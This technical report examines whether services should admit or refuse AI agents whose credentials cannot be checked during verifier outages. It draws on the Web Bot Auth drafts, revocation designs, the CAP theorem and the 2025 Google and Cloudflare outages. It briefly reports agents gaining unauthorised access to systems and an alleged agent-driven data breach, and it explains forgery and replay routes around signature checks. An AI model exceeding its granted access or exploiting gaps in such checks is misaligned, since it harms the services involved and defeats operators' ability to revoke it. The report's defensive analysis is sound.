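# Failing open or failing closed when an AI agent's credentials cannot be checked

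## What an agent verifier does and why its absence forces a choice

In this report, an AI agent is an AI system that uses other organisations' services over a network on behalf of a person or company. It may compare prices, book a delivery or pay an invoice. The website, shop, bank or programming interface the agent uses is the relying service, which has to decide whether to serve the agent.

To support its request, the agent presents a credential, which is signed data that shows who runs the agent or what it may do. Credentials usually have an expiry date, but the person or company behind one may need to revoke it, or withdraw it before that date, because a thief has copied a key, for example, or the agent has started to do damage. Revocation doesn't change the agent's own copy, so the relying service depends on an outside party, the verifier, for the keys, status lists or live answers that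 a full check needs.

Verifiers and the networks that connect services to them can fail. A relying service that loses contact with its verifier can refuse the agents it cannot check (failing closed) or admit them (failing open). It can also use an answer it stored earlier (a cached verdict) for a limited time, but this only postpones the decision.

### The path of one request

Suppose a restaurant's agent sends an order to a wholesale ordering service. The service and all the figures given for it below are invented. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the first steps of such an exchange in detail. It comes from the Web Bot Auth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The current version, dated 1 September 2026, is a draft that the group may still change. It uses "verifier"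 to mean the relying service itself, because that service checks the signature.

The agent first composes an ordinary web request and signs parts of it with a private key. The signed parts must include at least the site or the full address that the request is for. The signature carries its creation time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. The request also carries a web address where the agent's operator publishes the matching public keys.

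Next the wholesale service needs the right key. It gets the address of the operator's key directory from the request, so on first contact it normally has to fetch the directory before it can check anything. Later requests from the same operator need no fetch while the stored copy is fresh.

Once the service has the key, it checks the signature, and any change to the signed parts makes the check fail. A successful check shows only that somebody who holds a key published at that address signed those parts of the message. As Meunier and Major point out, it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A signature that covers only the name of the site is also valid for any other request to that site until it expires, so an eavesdropper who captured a harmless price enquiry could attach its signature to an order.

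The service must then check whether anyone has revoked the credential, but the draft defines no way to revoke one. An operator whose key has leaked can remove it from its directory, but each relying service keeps accepting the key until it refreshes its own copy of the directory. In the draft's sample directory, that copy stays valid for 86,400 seconds (one day).

The service therefore has to check for revocation some other way. It might regularly download a signed list of withdrawn credentials or send the verifier a live query about this one credential. In the payment-authorisation system that the company ChainIT describes in its own white paper, *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), the choice depends on the transaction's risk. Some payments can proceed on a recent snapshot of credential status, while others need a live query.

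The verifier checks the order against the service's own rules last, and the order can fail here even if the credential passed every earlier check. The wholesaler may cap the size of an order, limit how often one agent can order, or reserve certain goods for human buyers.

### What the service can check alone

A relying service that already holds the right public key can check a signature without contacting anyone else, and it needs only a clock to check the expiry date. Both checks keep working during an outage. They cover everything that was fixed when the operator issued the credential and the agent signed the request.

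They cannot cover what has happened since. If the restaurant's software supplier began signing with a new key this morning, the wholesaler has no copy of that key and cannot test the signature. A revocation also happens later and is recorded elsewhere. Blackburn and colleagues point out that an agent can produce a valid signature after its sponsor's authority has changed.

Current permission belongs in the same category as new keys and revocation because it can change during a task. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe that an agent's task can outlast the conditions under which somebody approved it. A manager may withdraw approval while the agent's message is still waiting in a queue, or a helper agent may carry on after the agent that delegated the work has changed its plan. Checking only the first call would miss both changes.

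Designers can rely more on local checks, but this makes tokens harder to revoke. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) states that if the receiver can validate every part of a token by itself, revoking that token becomes extremely hard or even impossible. An online revocation endpoint makes revocation possible again, but each validation then requires a network call, which adds some delay. The paper accepts this in most cases because network access is now so widespread. That reasoning is fair for delay but weaker for outages, because even a reliable network sometimes fails, and the revocation check then fails for every agent at once.

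Very short credential lifetimes shift the dependence on an outside party to the issuer but don't remove it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that nobody can reliably announce that a credential is no longer valid unless a central provider stays in contact with everyone who might check it. Current decentralised systems therefore use credentials that expire quickly, so that the issuer can withdraw one by declining to renew it. The paper adds that frequent reissue suits long-running agents badly. An agent with a ten-minute credential also needs its issuer every ten minutes. If the issuer goes down, all of its agents lose their credentials within ten minutes, and the services that rely on those credentials fail closed even though nobody chose that outcome.

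### What each default gives up

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) precisely specifies how to fail closed. It describes a program that sits between agents and the systems they control, and compares a revocation number tied to the agent's certificate with the number currently in force. At the design's higher assurance levels, a broker that cannot fetch the current number treats the certificate's number as outdated and rejects the request, just as it would if the certificate had been revoked. A broker that failed open would instead treat the credential as valid until it received notice of a revocation.

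Failing closed shuts out legitimate agents. When the verifier goes down, every service that depends on it turns away every agent, even though nothing is wrong with the agents or the services.

Failing open keeps orders coming in but disables a less visible safety mechanism. If many relying services check the same agent's credential, revoking that credential can stop a dangerous agent at all of them. While services admit agents they cannot check, whoever is responsible for the agent can still revoke its credential, but doing so won't stop the agent at those services.

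Recent incidents explain why people want such a switch. According to Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue*, the Spanish data protection agency received its first notice of a personal data breach allegedly carried out by an AI agent, which found weaknesses, logged in, and could then alter personal data and open invoices. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their own agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during testing. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, considers revocability a basic requirement for agents that buy things. He wants a real person to be able to withdraw an agent's authority at any time, which is hard to guarantee when the verifier is down.

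Revoking an agent's credential has limits even when the verifier is up. An intruder that enters through a software flaw doesn't need to present an agent credential, so revocation would probably have done little about the first steps of the Spanish breach. Revocation works against agents that depend on their credentials, at services that require them.

### Why engineering cannot remove the choice

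Better equipment makes outages rarer and shorter, but a service still has no way to avoid both errors during an outage.

Suppose the link between the wholesale service and its verifier breaks at noon, and the restaurant's agent places an order at 12:05. The agent's credential may still be valid, or the restaurant may have revoked it at 12:02, after which the verifier recorded the change but could not tell the service. The service receives exactly the same messages in both cases, so any rule it follows, however sophisticated, must treat the order the same way in both. If it admits the agent, it risks accepting an order made with a revoked credential, and if it refuses, it risks turning away a good customer.

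This is a special case of a general result about computer networks. In 2000, Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and tolerance of network partitions all at once. Gilbert and Lynch proved it in 2002 in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. They consider a single stored value that several computers read and write. Consistency, in their strict sense, requires that a read that begins after a write has finished returns the value written or a later one. Availability requires that every request that reaches a working computer gets a response. A partition is a network failure that loses all messages between two groups of computers.

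In their proof, a write finishes in one group and then a read starts in the other. No message has crossed between the groups, so the second group behaves as if the write had not happened and returns the old value, which breaks consistency. The wholesale case is the same, with a revocation in place of the write and a credential check in place of the read. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) develops the same parallel between computer memory and agents' permissions, and warns that during a partition the central registry of permissions may diverge from the copies that agents have cached.

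The theorem fits this case only if refusing service to agents in good standing counts as giving up availability. In Gilbert and Lynch's model, a system that gives up availability may return nothing, whereas a relying service that fails closed returns a refusal without knowing the credential's status.

Clocks do not remove the impossibility either. In their second theorem, Gilbert and Lynch give every computer a timer and assume that each message either arrives within a known time or never arrives. A computer can then conclude that a message was lost, but it still cannot learn what the message contained. Timers do let a system give correct answers whenever all messages get through and risk stale ones only when some are lost. Gilbert and Lynch also define a weaker guarantee that permits stale answers during a cut, provided that the stale answers stop within a set time after messages flow again.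 This does little for a safety switch, because the set time starts only when the link has recovered, and nothing limits how long the cut may last.

The usual engineering remedies do not solve this problem. A verifier could push each revocation out to services instead of waiting for them to ask, but a service that received nothing could not tell whether there were no revocations or one had been lost. Regular "all is well" messages would reveal a cut connection but would not deliver the revocations it blocked. Backup verifiers make it less likely that a service loses contact with all of them at once, but they must pass revocations to one another, and a cut between two backups creates the same problem between them. A service can always honour a revocation that reached it before the cut, so the argument concerns those issued afterwards.

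Designs for agents must also either fail open or fail closed. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes a procedure for certifying that revoked authority can lead to no new actions. The procedure stays fail-closed during a partition, even if a provider never comes back. It does not count a timeout, exhausted retries, a majority vote or the agent's own assurance that it has stopped as success. Two of the design's eleven assumptions are needed only to show that the procedure eventually reaches a result. Without them, it remains safe but may wait forever.

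The partition theorem gives no reason to prefer one error to the other, but the older principle of fail-safe defaults does. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, recommends that a system deny access unless a permission allows it. The tutorial reasons that a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse people who should get in, and they soon complain, whereas a faulty mechanism for keeping people out tends to let them in, which may go unnoticed for a long time. A revocation list is a mechanism for keeping agents out, so a service that cannot obtain the list and carries on without it will admit agents whose credentials have been revoked.

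On its face, then, the principle favours failing closed, but it does not account for the disruption a refusal can cause. Saltzer and Schroeder recognised this problem when they discussed an owner who revokes access to a file while somebody is using it. They noted that letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the file is sensitive, but cutting the user off at once may cause severe disruption. When a verifier is unreachable, failing closed disrupts every agent that the service cannot check, so the extent of the disruption is worth estimating.

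### The two costs in the wholesale example

The invented wholesale service has 2,000 agents. Together they place 100 legitimate orders a minute, and each order earns the service $4. A misused agent, one that a thief has taken over or a fault has made harmful, can place 6 orders a minute. Each of those orders costs the service $80, perhaps because nobody pays for the goods.

If the verifier is out of reach for an hour and the service refuses everyone, it loses

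100 orders × 60 minutes × $4 = $24,000.

If it admits everyone, each misused agent among them costs

6 orders × 60 minutes × $80 = $28,800.

One misused agent therefore does more damage in an hour than turning away all 2,000. But the service loses the $24,000 in every hour of refusal, even if no agent is being misused, although some buyers will come back later and reduce the loss. Failing open loses $28,800 for each misused agent active in that hour, and nothing if there are none.

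The sums also don't show how much faster a misused agent can order. The average registered agent orders once every 20 minutes, while a misused one at full speed orders once every 10 seconds, or 120 times as often.

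## Telling an unreachable verifier from a failed check

Both sums assume that the wholesale service can detect when its verifier is unreachable. But its only evidence is that it could not confirm an order's credential, and a forged credential can cause that as easily as a broken network link. The service therefore has to determine why the check failed before it applies any rule for outages.

A wrong diagnosis does harm under either default. If the service fails open and mistakes a forgery for an outage, it lets the forger in. If it fails closed, it refuses the order in both cases, but when it mistakes an outage for a forgery, it may also block a good customer's agent and keep it out after the verifier has recovered. When it mistakes a forgery for an outage, it raises no alarm and invites the forger to try again in a few minutes.

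Logs that record outages as forgeries would probably also teach the staff who watch for attacks to ignore real forgeries. The network company Cloudflare described the same problem in web browsers in *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters*. If a browser shows a security warning whenever it cannot fetch a certificate's status, it will sometimes warn about a site that has nothing wrong with it, and people learn to click through the warnings.

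### Verified, invalid and unverified

In the Web Bot Auth draft, Meunier and Major advise relying services to distinguish three outcomes. A request is verified if its signature and key pass every check. It is invalid if a check fails, for example because somebody altered a signed part of the request or the signature has expired. It is unverified if the service cannot get enough information to decide, perhaps because the operator's key directory did not respond.

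The wholesale service can call a signature false only if it has the claimed signer's key. Without that key, it cannot tell even a clumsy forgery from a genuine order, so both are unverified. A forger can cause this deliberately by naming a key directory that does not exist.

Anybody can write a known software supplier's address in a request. The draft therefore treats the address as an unverified claim, and forbids services to base any policy on it, until they have fetched it and found a key there that matches the signature. This means the wholesaler cannot admit unverified orders during an outage just because they name a supplier it knows.

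Each service decides for itself what to do with unverified requests. While sites are still adopting the system, Meunier and Major consider it safer to treat "unverified" as one signal among several than to equate it with either of the other outcomes. A service can fall back on older methods, such as network addresses, its own list of approved clients, or reputation, but it should not trust an identity on the basis of a signature it cannot check. The wholesaler would treat an unverified order from the restaurant as it treated such orders before agents began to sign them.

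### No answer, and an answer without the key

Suppose the wholesaler holds a copy of the supplier's key from yesterday. The copy has expired, so the service fetches the directory again.

If the directory returns a list without that key, the service replaces its own copy with that list and stops accepting the key. The list is newer than the copy and comes from the address whose owner decides which keys are valid.

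If nothing comes back, the service has learned nothing about the key. The effect of a failed fetch on the odds that the supplier has removed the key is

odds after = odds before × P(no answer if removed) ÷ P(no answer if kept).

An outage unrelated to the key is equally likely whether the key is good or bad, so it doesn't change the odds that the key is bad. An outage would raise those odds if key thieves also tended to attack directories. A list without the key does raise them, because a working directory would hardly ever omit a key that the supplier still publishes.

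The draft therefore forbids a service from deleting a stored key just because a fetch failed. Without this rule, an operator's outage would revoke its keys at every service at once.

The draft accepts only a response with status 200 ("OK") and treats every other status, including a redirect, as a failed lookup. Taking a directory down so that its address returns 404 ("not found") therefore does not revoke a stolen key. To revoke the key, the operator has to keep the directory running and publish a list without it. A maintenance page can also arrive with status 200, and software that read it as an empty list would wrongly delete every key.

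Taken literally, the rule also covers status 304 ("not modified"), which is harmless. The draft encourages conditional requests, in which a service asks for the directory only if it has changed. If it hasn't, the normal reply is 304, which confirms the stored copy but isn't 200. Implementers will presumably follow ordinary web practice and accept the 304, but the draft should specify this.

A more serious problem is that the draft labels a request "unverified" both when the agent's directory doesn't respond and when it responds without the agent's key, unless the service holds the key from elsewhere. A wholesaler with the rule "admit unverified agents" would therefore admit an agent whose key the supplier removed this morning, even though the directory is working. The draft does require services to distinguish these cases, but only when deciding what to do with stored keys. A service that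 wants a separate rule for outages needs to record why each request was unverified and apply the rule only when the lookup failed.

### Trying again

The draft's operating advice is non-binding. A service may cache a failed lookup for up to five minutes to save itself and the directory repeated work, but a cached failure does not prove the signature invalid. Unless its own policy differs, the service should treat network failures, failures to set up an encrypted connection, and server errors as temporary. It should retry after growing delays, perhaps one second, then two, then four, up to some ceiling. Randomizing each delay keeps thousands of services from retrying at the same instant. If the directory specifies when to retry, the service should wait until then.

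If a busy service remembers a failed lookup for five minutes, a brief fault can affect many orders. Suppose one software supplier's agents place 40 of the invented wholesaler's 100 orders a minute. If a one-second fault makes a lookup fail, the remembered failure will affect 200 orders over the five minutes. Refusing them would cost $800.

Services should also merge lookups. If 40 orders arrive while the service is waiting for the same directory, it needs only one fetch. Each fetch needs a time limit, because a malicious directory could tie up the service by replying very slowly. Meunier and Major also suggest limiting the size of the reply and the number of keys, but give no figures. A limit that is too tight causes failures too, because a request stays unverified when the service cuts its fetch short.

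Older measurements of website certificate checks give a rough scale for the time limit. A web browser can ask the organisation that issued a website's certificate whether it is still good, and a server called a status responder replies. Chung, Lok and colleagues (2018), in *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*, cite a median of 291 milliseconds for such a check in 2012 and 20 milliseconds in 2016. A limit of a second or two would be well above either median, but the medians don't show how long the slowest replies took.

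Retries do little if the directory stays down, and many checks then fail at once. Meunier and Major warn that one operator's outage affects every request that names its directory, at every service whose stored copy expires during the outage. If copies last a day and services fetched them at times spread evenly over the day, a two-hour outage affects one service in twelve, and a day-long outage affects them all.

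### A stolen key during an outage

What happens to a leaked key if its operator has removed it from the directory, but the directory is down when a service's stored copy expires?

The draft is inconsistent about whether a service may use an expired copy of the keys. It states that services stop accepting a removed key once their copy expires, and it warns about simultaneous failures on the assumption that requests start to fail when the copy expires. But it also bans services from deleting keys after a failed fetch, so that an outage does not act as a revocation, and this ban would achieve little if an expired copy were unusable. The draft also tells services to follow the web's general caching rules, which let a cache that has lost its connection use an expired copy unless the publisher has forbidden it. None of these passages limits how old the copy may become. Meunier and Major have published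 only one version since the working group adopted the draft, and a later version may settle the point.

Using an expired copy of the directory while the directory is down can be expensive. Suppose the wholesaler fetched the directory at 11:00 on Monday, a thief copied the key at noon, and the supplier removed it at 13:00. If the directory is working, the wholesaler stops accepting the key at 11:00 on Tuesday. If the directory is down from 10:00 on Tuesday until 10:00 on Wednesday and the wholesaler keeps using its expired copy, it accepts the thief's orders for another 23 hours. At the invented rate of $28,800 an hour, that adds $662,400 to the loss. Stopping at 11:00 avoids this loss but leaves all of the supplier's honest agents unverified for those 23 hours.

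An outage can prolong the life of a stolen key, and the draft does not prevent this. The draft calls short signature lifetimes the only remedy that works faster than removing the key. They help against an eavesdropper who has copied one signature, but a thief who holds the private key can make new ones. The key's expiry date limits how long the thief can use it, if the service enforces that date. In the draft's sample directory, it is 30 days after the key becomes valid. An operator can also mark its directory so that caches must not use expired copies, but then its own agents can't be verified if the directory is down when a cached copy expires. If the operator doesn't do this, the service must set a maximum age for cached copies itself.

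A companion proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), would let services learn of some removals sooner. It describes registries that list agents, and a registry operator may send out a signed notice when it removes an entry. The notice is only advisory, and the service should confirm it by fetching the registry again, though not necessarily at once. If the registry stops responding after the notice arrives, the service has a signed statement of removal that it cannot confirm. That statement is still far better evidence of removal than a failed fetch alone, so suspending the agent until a fetch succeeds seems sensible.

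### Where the fault lies

A key directory is one of several parts that can fail. Many services also use a status list of withdrawn credentials. Some leave the checking to a separate decision service, which examines each request and returns a verdict. The last two rows of the table show cases that are not outages, for comparison.

| What has happened | How it shows at the relying service | What it proves about the credential |
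|---|---|---|
| Name lookup fails | The verifier's web address leads to no machine | Nothing |
| Timeout | The connection never opens, or the reply stops partway | Nothing |
| Status list is stale | The list's signature is good, but the date for its next update has passed | What the issuer had recorded when it made the list, and nothing later |
| Decision service has crashed | Requests arrive without a verdict, or internal errors rise while outside lookups still work | Nothing, because no check took place |
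| Verifier answers wrongly | The reply looks normal but conflicts with another source or with recent history | Less than it seems to, and one reply alone may give no hint of the error |
| Service's own network is at fault | Unrelated verifiers all fail at once, although other networks can reach them | Nothing |
| Directory answers without the key | The reply has status 200, and the list lacks the key | The operator has removed the key or has not yet published it |
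| Signature does not fit a key the service holds | The check fails without any outside contact | Somebody altered the request or signed it with a different key |

A status list can mislead even before it expires. *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026) reports that lists are usually updated at intervals of a day to a month, and that publishing a new one can take days. A credential that appears on an old list is probably still revoked, because most revocations are permanent, but one that does not appear may have been revoked since the list was published.

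Live status responders can reply "good", "revoked" or "unknown". As Chung and colleagues explain, "unknown" usually means that the responder does not handle that certificate, and the client may ask elsewhere. The reply does not mean that the responder is down.

Wrong answers are the hardest failure to catch. Chung and colleagues found responders that sent invalid replies, and cases where an issuer's published list disagreed with its live answers. Some replies were valid only from almost the moment of issue, so a computer with a slightly slow clock would reject them and the responder would seem to be at fault. If a faulty update empties a key directory, services that follow the Web Bot Auth rules will treat every key as removed. The optional signatures on a directory's reply don't help, because they are made only with listed keys, so a reply with an empty list would have none. A service could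 raise an alarm when all of an operator's keys vanish together, but a careful operator might remove them all deliberately after a break-in.

A crashed decision service can also be hard to notice because the draft allows a proxy, a server that stands in front of the website, to check signatures and pass on the result. If the proxy fails and orders still get through without a result, they may look like ordinary unsigned traffic. The wholesaler therefore needs separate marks for "checked, no signature" and "not checked". Part of a check can fail unnoticed too. Some services store the one-time numbers in signed requests to spot repeats. If that store is down, the signature still passes, but the service can no longer tell whether the request is new.

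A service needs more than one test to find out whose network is at fault. APNIC's *Incorporating OCSP Must-Staple into certificates* (2019) describes a two-hour failure at the certificate company Comodo during the 2018 study. Only the test machines in Oregon, Sydney and Seoul detected it, so a service in Seoul would have found the responder down while services elsewhere were using it normally. Another 14 responders failed at the same time, eight with names that pointed to Comodo's responder and six that shared its network address. When several verifiers fail together, the service may have lost its own connection, or the verifiers may all depend on one machine. Testing the connection to an unrelated site helps distinguish the two.

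A directory may also be running normally but refuse requests from one service. A key fetch is automated traffic, so the operator's bot defences can block it. Meunier and Major therefore ask operators to exempt their directories from these defences.

### How often checking services fail

*Is the web ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (Chung, 2019), a summary of the 2018 study, reports that 36.8% of status responders had at least one outage during the four months of measurements, typically lasting a few hours. One three-hour outage in that time is a failure rate of only about 0.1%, but all the failed checks fall within the same three hours. In one outage, on 3 August, every request to the responders of two other certificate issuers, WoSign and StartSSL, failed for an hour from every region in the test.

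These figures are now historical, and part of the system they describe no longer exists. The certificate issuer Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP responders on 6 August 2025 and now publishes only revocation lists, as it announced in *OCSP service has reached end of life* (2025). It gave privacy as the main reason, since a responder learns which sites people visit, and also wanted simpler systems. Anyone who relies on the issuer may now miss an outage that a live query would have revealed at once, because a download can fail unnoticed while the old list is still valid.

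Chung and colleagues measured website certificates, not agents' credentials. The American outages of November 2026 are a more useful recent example of how large services fail, although none of the reports concerns an agent verifier. Microsoft's email and messaging services failed on 12 November for nearly 24 hours. Microsoft blamed an undetected software defect combined with more traffic and less server capacity, according to Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks*. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration halted departures nationwide for about four hours. A new router had flooded the agency's own network with connection signals, according to Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*. A software bug then delayed payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, and a faulty internal update disrupted Apple's services on 17 November.

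Several of these failures would have been hard to diagnose from outside. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that more than 80% of Microsoft's gateway servers stopped responding, and that the fault also broke connectors that feed OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI services. If 80% of a verifier's gateways were down and requests reached them at random, there would be a 67% chance that at least one of five attempts succeeded. A single good reply after several failures therefore does not show that a verifier has recovered. The FAA's failure was also partial, affecting 17 of 22 major control centres and leaving some radio and radar links working.

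On 13 November, the payroll and personnel company Workday was testing its recovery site when services there suddenly connected to the live databases. Workday shut customers out while it checked the data, and to them the deliberate shutdown looked much like a crash. A verifier should also stop responding when there is reason to doubt its records, because the services that rely on it can recognise a missing response more easily than a wrong one.

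Observers disagree about whether such weeks will become more common. Downdetector, which collects users' complaints, logged 6.4 million American reports in the seven days to 17 November, four times the usual number. On 17 November it flagged 67 services, compared with 16 on a typical day. But in *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026), Downdetector's research director, Mark Giles, said the timing looked like a coincidence. Excluding the pandemic years, outages in the site's American and British data have become rarer since about 2022. Large outages, with more than 50,000 American reports about one company in a day, occur slightly more than once a week.

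The rival explanation for the outages is that organisations are rushing to repair flaws that AI models have found. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a newspaper's claim that bank executives and the National Security Agency told members of Congress this privately, though Stanciuc's own outlet had not verified the claim. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. None of the organisations involved called its outage an attack. Downdetector cannot identify the causes of outages, so its figures cannot show which explanation is right. If hurried repairs caused the outages, verifiers that run the same software may start to fail in the same week, and a backup verifier with that software would offer less protection than its operator expects.

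## Refusing or admitting every agent: what outages have shown

Once the wholesale service knows it cannot reach its verifier, it needs a rule for the orders that keep arriving. The simplest rules are to refuse every agent or to admit every agent. There are good arguments for both, and large outages in 2025 showed how each works in practice. The checks that failed in those outages, however, dealt with usage limits, staff logins and website visitors rather than AI agents.

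### The case for refusal

Refusing a legitimate order usually only delays it. If the wholesaler turns away a restaurant's agent at 12:05, the restaurant can try again at 14:00, telephone, or buy elsewhere for a day, and the wholesaler can work out afterwards what it lost. Accepting a thief's order is harder to undo, because the goods may have left the warehouse by the time the verifier is back. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) similarly distinguishes an AI model's reasoning, which people can ignore or revise, from its actions, which change the outside world and often cannot be reversed.

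Refusing everyone also keeps revocations effective, including those issued after the link broke.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* describes a broker with a strict rule: if it cannot reach the revocation service, it treats the credential as revoked. Jun He and Deying Yu built a working prototype that handles changes to cloud systems, such as opening a port in a firewall. Agents hold no standing passwords for those systems. Instead, an agent presents a certificate for one change, and if the broker accepts it, the broker obtains a short-lived credential that covers only that change.

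A single revocation number covers every agent, so raising it invalidates every certificate signed earlier. One number is easy to distribute, but stopping one agent this way means all the others need new certificates. The broker fetches the current number every five seconds, and each copy expires after five seconds. If the connection breaks, the broker starts refusing every change within five seconds and continues until the connection returns.

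The developers measured the broker's speed on Amazon's live cloud, but they tested this rule by simulating a broken connection, to avoid disrupting their own systems. The broker refused all 1,000 test requests once its stored answer had expired. This confirms that the code follows the design, but the program presumably takes the same path each time, so repeating one simulated fault a thousand times adds little to the first few trials. The test also counted every refusal as a success, so it doesn't measure how much useful work a real outage would block.

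The rule covers only new credentials, and the temporary credentials that Amazon's cloud issues last at least 15 minutes. A credential that the broker obtained just before a revocation can therefore remain valid long after the five-second limit. The design relies on the credential's narrow scope to limit what anyone could do with it during that time.

If the broker fails, all agents' changes stop. In 25 simulations where the broker crashed before contacting the cloud, no change went through. But a crash can use up the agent's certificate, and the agent then has to apply for another. The developers recommend running copies of the broker in several data centres. They also leave human operators a separate emergency route that has its own credentials, triggers an alert every time it is used and keeps a permanent record.

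Human operators can cover for the broker because firewall changes are rare, but the wholesaler's agents place 6,000 orders an hour. If an employee needed 30 seconds to approve each one, an hour's outage would create 50 hours of work.

In Faramesh, Fatmi's design, a program called the governor returns "permit", "defer" or "deny" for each proposed action. The tool that would carry out the action requires a signed permit for that exact action. If the governor doesn't respond, the tool does nothing, so it needs no special rule for outages.

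A deferred action waits until something changes, such as a manager approving it, and then goes through a fresh decision. The wholesaler could hold orders this way during an outage and decide on them afterwards. This would recover only part of the $24,000 lost in an hour of refusal, because restaurants have little use for fish that arrives a day late.

Fatmi also tested the failure rule. In 200 trials with timeouts or a kill switch, the governor denied or deferred every action. But all the paper's results come from a single workstation that ran the governor as one process, so they show what happens when a decision is late but are much weaker evidence about several governors that lose contact with one another. If the network connection is lost, the design requires the governor to deny or defer actions, depending on the operator's configuration.

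Another of Fatmi's figures fits poorly with the claim that nothing runs without a permit. The paper defines "coverage" as one minus the share of attempts in which an action ran without a valid permit, and reports 0.9993 for normal operation. Taken literally, 7 in every 10,000 attempts ran without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test program injected, but a fail-closed rule should hold under those conditions too. In a separate test, none of 10,000 attempts to bypass the governor succeeded, so the coverage figure may count some attempts that the tool refused as having run.

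### Google's crashed quota check

Neither paper measured the harm caused by refusal. An outage at Google on 12 June 2025 gives a better idea of it, because a broken check made many of the company's online services reject requests for hours. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's full incident report. The outage disrupted orders and payments in Ventrata's web checkout.

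The program that failed, Service Control, checks each request to Google's programming interfaces before Google serves it. The request must be authorised and must comply with the customer's policies and quota, which limits how much of a service the customer may use. Each region runs its own copy of the program with its own database, but a policy change reaches every database within seconds.

On 29 May, Google had added a new quota check to Service Control. It introduced the change region by region as a precaution, but the new code would run only after a particular kind of policy change, so the rollout never tested it. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the databases. The new code could not handle them, and in every region Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same fields and crashed again.

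Requests failed because the program that should have approved them was not running, so the check failed closed by accident.

Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. They had built an off switch for the new code, and by 40 minutes into the outage they had applied it everywhere. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) preserves Google's preliminary account, which describes this step as bypassing the quota check. In effect, the engineers ended the outage by manually making the check fail open.

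Most regions recovered within two hours, but the large region us-central1 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. As copies of Service Control restarted there, they all read from the same database at once and overloaded it, because Google had not programmed them to wait for random intervals. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some of the traffic to other databases. Several products then had backlogs to clear. The last product to recover, which runs AI models for customers, returned to normal 7 hours and 27 minutes after the outage began.

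A verifier could relapse in the same way. When it comes back, every service that has been refusing agents will request fresh credential checks at the same moment, and the agents will be retrying too. The Web Bot Auth draft's advice to randomise retries addresses this problem.

The failure spread from Google's customers to their customers. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) records 2 hours and 56 minutes of failed or degraded services at the software company. Persona, which verifies identities for other companies, also became unreliable because of the quota check at Google, its supplier. Its report, *Widespread platform outage due to Google Cloud issues* (2025), lists identity verification among the affected services. Google's public status page was down as well, and the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes started. Some customers also lost their monitoring because it ran on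 Google's cloud.

The outage had less effect on work already under way. According to Google's preliminary account, it did not affect existing data streams or rented computing resources. Agents that are already logged in could also keep working through an outage. If the wholesaler checks credentials only at login, refusing new logins would not stop a dangerous agent that logged in before the outage.

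### Whether a safety check should fail open too

After the outage, Google promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that one broken check would no longer block requests. This is sensible for quotas. A customer that exceeds its quota for three hours may slow things down for others, but the excess is usually modest, and Google can enforce the limit again afterwards.

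On most days, a revocation check changes nothing for nearly all agents, and it is useful only because it stops the few whose credentials have been revoked. During an outage, those few may do damage that the service cannot reverse when the check returns. A three-hour outage that hardly matters for quotas is long enough for one misused agent to cost the wholesaler $86,400.

The separation Google promised is useful for safety checks. When one program handles both authorisation and quotas, a fault in the quota code can block properly authorised requests, and an engineer in a hurry might switch off both. If the two are separate, quotas can fail open while authorisation fails closed. The report does not specify which parts will fail open. Its wording could include authorisation, but Google can hardly intend that, since it would open customers' data to strangers.

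Some limits serve as both quotas and safeguards against misuse. The wholesaler may cap each agent's orders to share out scarce stock, but the same cap also limits how fast a thief's agent can order. If the cap and the revocation check both fail open, losses can reach $28,800 an hour for each misused agent.

### Cloudflare's login and visitor checks

Cloudflare had an outage on the same day. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, trace it to Workers KV, a storage system that many Cloudflare products use for settings and identity data. Part of Workers KV depended on an outside cloud provider that had failed. They don't name the provider, but it was very probably Google, because Cloudflare noticed its first failures within minutes of the start of Google's outage. About 90% of requests to Workers KV failed, and Cloudflare's outage lasted 2 hours and 28 minutes.

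Cloudflare's login product, Access, controls who can reach a company's internal applications. Cloudflare designed it to fail closed when it cannot fetch a user's identity or the rules for an application. It did so, and every login that relied on a user's identity failed.

Programs that presented a service token or their own certificate still got in, as did users whom Access admitted by network address. An AI agent with a service token could therefore have kept working while the company's employees were locked out. Hartman and Desai do not mention whether customers could have revoked such a token during the outage.

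Even for people, Access did not close completely. It refused all new identity-based logins, but people who were already connected to servers through it when the storage failed apparently stayed connected. Access could no longer save the logs of the commands they typed.

Turnstile, Cloudflare's check on website visitors, ended up closer to failing open. A visitor who passes its challenge receives a token, and the website queries Cloudflare to confirm that the token is valid. During the outage, many of these queries failed or timed out, which blocked genuine visitors. Cloudflare's staff then used off switches they had prepared for such an incident. This let visitors through again, but it also meant that a website might accept the same token several times.

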